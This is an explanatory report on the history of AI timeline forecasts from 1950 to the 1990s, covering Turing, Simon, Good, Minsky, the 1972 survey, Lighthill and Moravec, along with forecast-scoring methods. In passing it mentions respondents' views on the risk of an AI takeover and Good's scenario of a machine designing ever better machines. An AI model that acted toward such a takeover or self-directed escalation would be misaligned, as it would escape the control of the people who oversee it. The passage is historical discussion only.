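# Forecasting human-level AI: the record since 1950, and whether breakthroughs can be foreseen

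## What a forecast of human-level AI claims and how it is scored

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that matches people across most mental work. Forecasts of when it will arrive go back to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes confident predictions ranging from AI being just around the corner to its being impossible. The forecasters now include AI researchers who answer surveys, futurists, members of the public on forecasting websites, and analysts who extrapolate from trends in computing power. The main questions are how accurate the forecast dates have been and whether anyone could have foreseen the field's sudden advances, above all the 2012 revival of deep learning (machine learning with neural networks of many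 layers). Answering either question requires knowing what a given forecast claimed, which is often less clear than its date.

### What "human-level" can mean

The oldest standard is the Turing test, which covers only conversation. Judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person, and the machine passes if they fail often enough. Armstrong and Sotala summarise Turing's own forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000.

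Later forecasters mostly defined human-level AI by the work machines can do. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who polled AI specialists in 2012 and 2013, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) kept that typical-human standard for a larger survey. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the same term for a much harder standard. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define HLMI as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They ask separately about full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more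 cheaply than people. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and both exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used HLMI to mean machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

A chat program that no judge can tell from a human being passes the Turing test. It may explain flawlessly how to wire a new house, but it cannot pull cable through a wall. Full automation of labour also requires a machine that does an electrician's work better and more cheaply than the electrician, because a single remaining occupation is enough to block it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents thought it would take 17 years before machines had an even chance of physically wiring a new home. The same chat program might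 or might not meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, depending on how many professions can be practised through a keyboard and whether those count as "most" professions.

Brief questions hide differences in what forecasters mean by human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) discusses interviews in which the researcher Pei Wang took AI "roughly as good as humans" to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever it could do in practice. Nils Nilsson, asked about human-level AI in the same series, took the question to be when machines could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. If both men had given only a year, a reader who averaged their answers would have combined dates for two different events.

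Artificial general intelligence (AGI), now the most widely used term, has no agreed definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list definitions that range from doing most economically valuable work to matching the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. Even this review, which language models largely drafted under human direction, confuses some definitions. It says AI Impacts' full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although the survey's wording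 excludes that requirement. It also applies Müller and Bostrom's wording about a typical human to AI Impacts' HLMI, which is a far stricter standard.

### The form of a forecast

The simplest forecast is a single year. Armstrong and Sotala quote the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Anyone can check it once the year is over, if the rules for the test are agreed. But the prediction doesn't include a probability. As AI Impacts pointed out, one person "predicts" the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another gives the year by which it seems almost certain. For someone with wide uncertainty, those years could be decades apart.

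Surveys get around this by asking for probabilities in two ways. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each would apply. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that the event would have happened by then. A person with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both versions. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. A difference caused by wording alone is called a framing effect. The researchers do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

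The headline date from such a survey is also calculated from the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI. A typical respondent may not have given that year. If half of a panel were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2100, the averaged curve would stay at 50% for the 65 years in between, and the choice of a headline year from that period would be close to arbitrary. The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a missed date would not count against the forecast if a war had halted research.

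### Checking a date that has not arrived

Nobody can score a forecast of "50% by 2047" until the event happens or 2047 ends, and even then we will learn little from the score. The same survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If 2027 ends without it, the forecast will not have failed, because the respondents collectively gave that outcome a 90% chance. A single outcome can prove a probability wrong only if the probability was 0% or 100%. Human-level AI is a one-time event that, on the stricter definitions, has not occurred, so, as Sarma and colleagues observe, nobody has a track record of forecasting it. Three weaker checks are available in the meantime.

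The most useful approach is to ask about specific tasks that AI might achieve soon. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 such milestones, including folding laundry and building a payment-processing website from scratch. They called a task feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Forecasts of these milestones can be scored in a reasonable time. But a forecaster can be good at predicting next year's test scores and still be poor at predicting when machines will do everything, and nobody can measure how the two skills are related until the larger event happens.

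Forecasts can be checked for consistency before the predicted dates arrive. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, yet the 2023 respondents dated the two almost seventy years apart, at 2047 and 2116. Unless they read the questions as describing quite different events, at least one of the dates must be wrong. Such checks can show that a set of forecasts contains an error, but not which forecast is wrong.

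One can also track how the forecast date moves between surveys, provided the question stays the same. AI Impacts kept its HLMI definition the same: *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, uses the definition that the 2023 survey repeated. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. People have long suspected that AI forecasts follow a moving horizon, with human-level AI always the same number of years away. A pure moving horizon would have made the 2016 date six years later by 2022, but the date moved one year earlier. The 13-year shift that followed is harder to interpret. It came after a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and may reflect sensible learning or excitement. A careful forecaster's probability of human-level AI by a fixed year should not drift steadily over many surveys, because if she can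 predict which way it will move next, she should change it now.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts can be graded exactly when there are many of them and the outcomes are known. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it for rain forecasts, *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) takes all the days given a 70% chance of rain, sees whether it rained on about 70% of them, and does the same for every other probability the forecaster used. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early table of this sort in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), comparing 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain was more common when the forecaster thought it more likely, but when he gave it a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

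Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on each rainy day and 0% on each dry day. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Some procedures even guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of meteorology.

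The Brier score takes account of both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so for yes-or-no events his scores are twice the modern ones.) Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for three milestones by some date, with the outcomes shown below. Both columns are invented.

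| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes a convincing hit song | 0.8 | happened (1) | 0.04 |
| Robot folds laundry as well as a person | 0.6 | did not happen (0) | 0.36 |
| Robot wires a new house | 0.1 | did not happen (0) | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. If she had rounded her probabilities to certainties (1, 1 and 0), she would have been right on the same two milestones, but the miss on laundry would have added a full point to the sum, and her score would have been 0.33.

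Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ and states $f$. Her expected score is $p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$, which rearranges to $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The first term vanishes only when $f = p$, so that forecast gives her the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the unsquared gap lacks this property. Under it, someone who believes in a 70% chance expects an average error of 0.42 if she states 70% and 0.30 if she states 100%, so she would score better by exaggerating.

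No forecaster can remove the second term, $p(1-p)$, without learning more about the individual events. For a fair coin this term is 0.25, and a person who knows only that the coin is fair cannot expect a better score.

Perfect foresight scores 0. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, uses this as its baseline. Picking each probability at random between 0 and 1 scores about 0.33 on average, a figure given in *Foresight Arena* (2026). Random guessing scores worse than always saying 50% because some of the guesses land near 0 or 1 on the wrong side. Kučinskas and colleagues report that superforecasters, generalists chosen for their record on short-range questions, scored 0.086 on a test named ForecastBench.

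A score below 0.25 does not by itself show skill, because some sets of questions are easier than others. In a ten-day example of Brier's, it rained three times, and a forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that people on open forecasting websites can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Its remedy is to compare forecasters within each question.

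Luck also matters when the list is short. The winner of a World Cup prediction tournament, who led by 0.002, concluded in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) that he had probably been lucky. The paper shows that if two people's forecasts typically differ by $\delta$ over $N$ events, chance alone produces a standard deviation of up to $\delta/\sqrt{N}$ in the difference between their scores. For two forecasters who typically differ by 0.2 on 32 AI milestones, that is up to 0.035, so a lead of 0.02 would be little evidence that one is better. Luck is probably a bigger problem with AI milestones than with football matches, because one new technique can bring several milestones forward together, and 32 linked outcomes carry less information than 32 separate ones.

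### Four ways to anticipate a breakthrough

In this report, a breakthrough is a result that makes a task feasible much sooner than most specialists expected at the time. Someone might anticipate the capability, the method, the date or the consequences, and each is a separate question.

Foreseeing the capability means saying that machines will be able to do a particular thing. This is the easiest of the four to get right, because a forecast that something will happen "eventually" has no deadline to miss. Foreseeing the method means naming the technique that will succeed while rival techniques still look plausible. Foreseeing the date means giving a span of years narrow enough that the forecast could turn out to be wrong. Foreseeing the consequences means describing what will follow from the capability, in research or in the wider world.

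Armstrong and Sotala sort AI predictions along similar lines, and their examples show that a prediction can offer one kind of foresight without the others. Turing's forecast specified a capability and a date. The proposal to build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan gives a method but no date. The economist Robin Hanson argued that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. His argument is about consequences, and it could be correct even if nobody ever builds such a machine.

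Most specialists get the date of a breakthrough wrong by definition, because a result they had expected on time would not count as one. Their surprise therefore doesn't show whether the advance was predictable. It is harder to establish whether anyone had good reason, from evidence available beforehand, to expect it sooner than most specialists did, and whether that person made a forecast specific enough to have been wrong.

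## 1950–1973: the first predictions and the first survey

People still quote several forecasts that AI pioneers made between 1950 and 1970 as evidence that AI researchers have always promised too much. Most of the quotations are one sentence long, and some read differently in context. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original texts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but thinks people commonly exaggerate how extreme some of the famous predictions were.

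### Turing's fifty years

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described his test as an "imitation game" in which an interrogator questions two hidden players, a machine and a person, and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with about $10^9$ binary digits of storage to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Turing was forecasting a machine that could often fool people but might still be distinguishable from a person. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

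Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for these views. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, said that Turing wrote the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda, to make people take intelligent machines seriously. But the paper does estimate how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, thought that only a small fraction was used for higher kinds of thinking, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than $10^9$, about half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer he worked with held about 165,000 digits, but he considered $10^7$ already practicable and saw little need for faster machines.

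That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

$$60 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

This sum does not explain why he said fifty years, since 300 programmers would have finished in ten. Turing proposed instead to write a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, while the experimenter tried variations and kept the better ones. He expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

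Turing's hardware forecast was easily met, since an ordinary home computer in 2000 could store far more than $10^9$ binary digits. No machine had met his conversational standard by then, and people have argued since 2014 over whether one has. His idea that a machine could be taught has held up best, because the systems that now converse fluently learned to do so rather than following handwritten rules. But he gave no separate date for the child machine, and he said he did not know whether to start with chess or with teaching a machine English.

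### Simon in 1957 and 1960

On 14 November 1957 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now contained machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

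Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) also quotes the evidence Simon offered. One program had learned to tell two printed characters apart. Another, which he had built with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems in logic. Other machines designed small electric motors to a customer's specification, played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and composed music in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

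Only the chess prediction can be clearly tested, and it was wrong. As Conversable Economist notes, IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, forty years after the talk. The theorem and music predictions are harder to test because nobody had specified which theorems were important or which critics counted. A "competent judge" had already told Simon that the existing computer music was aesthetically interesting, so he could have regarded the music prediction as half fulfilled when he made it. This may help explain why he never thought he had failed. In emails headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), a philosopher asked him for a citation, and Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

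Simon's broadest claim in 1957 was that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would match the range to which people had applied their minds. He gave no date for this. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, he made one of the most quoted of all AI forecasts, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

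The quotation usually leaves out the next sentence, in which Simon said that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a job. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as fast as a person at clerical work and twice as fast at clearing rubble. If machines are scarce, an employer will use them for the clerical work and leave the rubble to people, even though the machines are better at both.

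Muehlhauser treats the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was talking about human-level AI, which seems too generous. Simon made two separate claims, one beginning "Technologically" and the next "Economically", and they are compatible because people can keep a comparative advantage over machines that can do everything. The context does show that he was not forecasting the end of human work. He also didn't say that machines would do every job more cheaply, which AI Impacts' definition of full automation requires. The technological claim still failed, since machines in 1980 were nowhere near able to do all the work a person could do. The economic claim did much better, and Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well" in describing how people and machines divided work by the end of the century.

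### Good's moving dates and Minsky's generation

The British mathematician and former cryptographer I. J. Good published four forecasts in eleven years, and his predicted dates changed over that time. He was unusual in giving margins of error. Muehlhauser's collection of passages includes all four forecasts.

| Written | What Good forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) |
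| 1962 | A machine that could take on the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More probable than not before 2001 |
| 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years |

He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In 1962 he reasoned from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a small lizard's brain and comparatively little time to get from there to a human one. He thought that once engineers could build the equivalent of a lizard's brain, a baby's brain would cost many times more but pose no new difficulty in principle, and the brain of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" in science. He estimated the price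 at $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion.

Good's 1959 forecast of twenty years was cautious, because it applied only if someone built the machine within a century, which he considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he gave that a 60% chance and twenty years was his median estimate, his probability of an artificial brain by 1979 was about 30%. He had dropped the condition by 1962, although he introduced the date with "for what it is worth".

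Between 1962 and 1970, he moved his predicted date for an ultraintelligent machine 16 years later, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. Such a sharp revision was not necessarily a mistake, because eight years of slow progress was evidence for a later date. But even the late end of his last range, 2004, passed without such a machine.

Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, was vaguer. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He lived until 2016, but the forecast cannot be scored because he wrote only that this "may" happen. He was more definite in 1967. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997. By then a computer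 could defeat the world chess champion, but none could hold an ordinary conversation for long.

### The *Life* quotation

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not a reliable record of what he said. In a November 1970 *Life* article, "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Darrach added that other researchers found this timetable a little wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

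Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made it up. Muehlhauser gathered further reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotes were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, though the team had never demonstrated it to him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that with the right equipment Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

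Minsky's account is not conclusive either. He recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. McCarthy was telling colleagues by 1972 that it might take five years or five hundred, so Minsky could have heard something similar by 1970. However, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, so a short timetable would not have been unusual at the time. It is safest to judge Minsky on his 1967 forecast, which he published under his own name.

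### Why quick progress seemed plausible

Many early researchers treated chess as a stand-in for thought in general. In a 1983 history quoted by Muehlhauser, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled a faith that anyone who found the essence of great chess playing would have found the core of human intelligence. On this view, all intelligent behaviour rested on a few principles, which researchers could isolate in a board game as easily as anywhere else.

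The method they developed for games was to look several moves ahead, give each resulting position an approximate score, and work backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. The early results were impressive. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved with practice, reached the level of a good county player, far above Samuel himself. But the results did not generalise, because the number of positions multiplies with every move ahead. With 35 legal moves at each turn, which is typical for chess, looking two moves ahead means considering 1,225 sequences, and six moves ahead about 1.8 billion. Researchers called this the combinatorial explosion, and Michie described almost the entire craft of AI as ways of fighting it.

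Small problems could hide this difficulty, though sometimes even a tiny one exposed it. Michie described an imaginary robot in a world with two places, "here" and "there". It had to move a red object from one to the other using three actions: pick up, let go and go. For the robot to find a plan by formal logic, a programmer had to write down what each action changed and everything it left unchanged. Those extra statements about what stayed the same made automatic deduction unmanageable even in this toy world.

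Most researchers also thought at first that working out how people think was a minor problem that would take a matter of years, according to Harvey Newquist's history of the field, which Muehlhauser quotes. But people do much of what they do well without knowing how. Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT as saying that when a person recognises a pattern, "very often the basis of his classification is unknown even to himself". Michie made the same point about moving around a room and assembling things by hand. People underrate these skills because they have practised them so long that "every man is a Grandmaster" at them.

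By 1973 the program DENDRAL could identify certain organic compounds better than post-doctoral chemists, while the robots of the time were learning to stack rings on pegs. One would not expect such a gap if intelligence had a single core that chess or chemistry could reveal.

Language caused similar trouble. Michie took an example from the researcher Terry Winograd in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Changing the last two words to "advocated revolution" makes "they" refer to the women instead of the councilmen. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a translator has to know something about politics to work out who "they" are.

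Some researchers also thought that existing computers were nearly good enough for human-level AI. In a 1961 discussion, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

### Dreyfus and the other doubters

The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He argued that people cope with ambiguity and pick out what matters in a situation without working through explicit rules, and that programs made of explicit rules and guided search would therefore stall once they left simplified problems. The difficulties that Michie described with robots and translation are largely what one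 would expect if he was right.

Historians disagree about how good the critique was. From McCorduck's account, Muehlhauser got the impression that Dreyfus argued badly and was ill informed. After reading the report, Muehlhauser concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He also concluded that AI researchers barely responded to Dreyfus or misrepresented him. Muehlhauser concedes that he read the report knowing how the next fifty years turned out.

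Dreyfus was too pessimistic when he treated an objection to one way of programming as a limit on machines in general. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", although he made clear elsewhere that he meant one programmed with the techniques of the day. Turing had answered the broader claim in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, but pointed out that people might still obey laws of nature that a machine could imitate. A machine that learns does not need its programmer to know the rules. Dreyfus also underrated the old methods in chess. He doubted that counting through moves could replace a strong player's sense of where to look, but Deep Blue later won largely by doing so.

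Some eminent engineers also had doubts, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has a simple function and groups of components work together. He thought this would be very difficult to invent. Two years later he called simulated networks of nerve cells an important line of research with a "long-range future", but expected few spectacular results from them within a decade or two. He wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all. Shannon gave no year for human-level AI, but he was right that simulated networks were promising and that they would not pay off soon.

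In 1961, McCarthy and Minsky publicly tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs, who was not a computer specialist, to be more optimistic. Minsky bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gave a more cautious estimate. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted computers to work as partners to people, and he needed to know how long such partnerships would be useful. He cited an Air Force study group that thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. That same year, Simon gave almost the same date for machines able to do any kind of work. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but said the fifteen "may be 10 or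 500".

### The 1972 survey

A handful of quotations cannot show what most researchers believed. The earliest known survey on when computing systems would exhibit intelligence at the adult human level is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, which Michie published in 1973. *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) presents the results more readably.

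| Answer in 1972 | Share | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The largest group, 42%, gave the most distant answer, and the middle respondent's date fell between 1992 and 2022. More than a quarter expected success about as quickly as Simon had in 1960, and they were wrong. The 42% were right if no machine had reached adult human intelligence by the end of 2022. The answers fit poorly with Darrach's report that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among researchers, although he may have talked to an unusually optimistic group.

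The poll is weak evidence for other reasons too. Nobody appears to have asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the original article explains little about the method and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The respondents were roughly divided over whether an AI takeover was a negligible or a substantial risk.

Researchers might also have answered the survey more hopefully in 1960 than in 1972, because the field had setbacks in between. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government then cancelled funding for translation projects. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not indicate how soon their authors expected human-level machines, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason than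 optimists to write their views down.

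## 1973–2005: caution among researchers, and dates derived from computing power

In 1972, the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked an outsider to assess AI research. The resulting report made it embarrassing to promise human-level AI by a given year, and few researchers did so over the next two decades. Most people who still gave dates worked them out from the speed of computers.

### The Lighthill report and the retreat from dates

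Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, was an outsider to AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and his survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He thought practical automation and computer models of the nervous system had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He was much harsher about general-purpose robots and problem solvers, and wrote that a program with broad human-like abilities "seems as remote as ever".

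Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, and observed that programs worked only when programmers had built in a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject. He reported that most people who had studied the matter thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn from a large store of knowledge before the end of the century, and they were right. But "able and respected" scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill suggested comparing such letters with the field's earlier predictions.

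His pessimism about particular tasks proved less accurate. Machine reading of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" to him, and he thought speech recognition could work only with tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the US Post Office was sorting mail with handwriting recognisers by the late 1990s, and that a 1992 program from Carnegie Mellon University could follow any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words.

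In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy replied that Lighthill had overlooked AI's main scientific work, the study of problem solving for its own sake. But he conceded Lighthill's point about forecasts. Researchers who thought they had found a general scheme for intelligence had published predictions based on it, and he wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

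McCarthy's own forecast was as guarded as it had been in 1972. A 1977 article that Muehlhauser found quotes him as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take "five to 500 years". He was describing a field that lacked ideas, which can't be scheduled. His range runs to 2477, so it is nearly impossible to prove wrong. McCarthy gave no midpoint, but spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale puts it at 50 years, or 2027.

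Funding cuts probably explain only part of this caution. Some of the histories that Muehlhauser read date the first "AI winter" from about 1973, when the US military research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI and the British government stopped funding it at all but two universities. But Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding up. Researchers were also finding that their demonstrations did not scale. Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively when he arrived in 1974, but that within a few years "the problems were looking more difficult".

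### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s and centred on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, usually written as a long list of rules, to a narrow job. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to work out which parts a customer's order needed. By 1986, R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. This success was consistent with Lighthill's pessimism, since he had said that programs did well when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject.

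In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had withdrawn after the Lighthill report. Some of the public may have understood "intelligent computers" to mean something close to human-level AI.

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about useful, narrow products. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but concluded that computer "thought" would need many more years of work to rise above "the idiot level". In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues against overselling, and its moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of the danger of an "AI Winter".

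A collection of published forecasts supports this reading. It contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power, and none depended on expert systems. The collection is incomplete, since Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that it omits, but it would probably contain more than three from this period if the boom had been about human-level AI.

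### Moravec's calculation

Moravec's method grew out of a disagreement with McCarthy, his doctoral adviser at Stanford. McCarthy thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that only ideas were missing. But in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s the laboratory's mainframe was hopelessly slow even at simple vision. He decided to estimate how much computing power would equal that of the whole brain and when engineers could supply it.

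The calculation needs an estimate of the brain's computing power, the power of a current machine, and the time that computers take to double in power:

$$\text{date} = \text{start year} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{brain power}}{\text{current power}}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. If the brain is eight times as powerful as today's machine, computing power must double three times to match it.

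For the brain's power, Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood what it did and had written programs that did something similar. A human retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that:

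$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

That is 100 million MIPS. Moravec put the power available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS, so it would have to grow by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. He said that computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. If power doubles every 18 months, the date is $1998 + 1.5 \times 17.6 \approx 2024$.

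Moravec took his own date from a graph of the computing power that $1,000 could buy. He chose that price because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. He predicted the 2020s, and in any case "before 2030". The formula gives much the same result from his figure for 1990, when $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Closing the gap would then have taken 26.6 doublings, which at 18 months each would end in 2030.

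The next table uses the 1998 starting point and changes the brain estimate by a factor of 1,000 in each direction.

| Brain's computing power | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 MIPS | 2006 | 2009 | 2013 |
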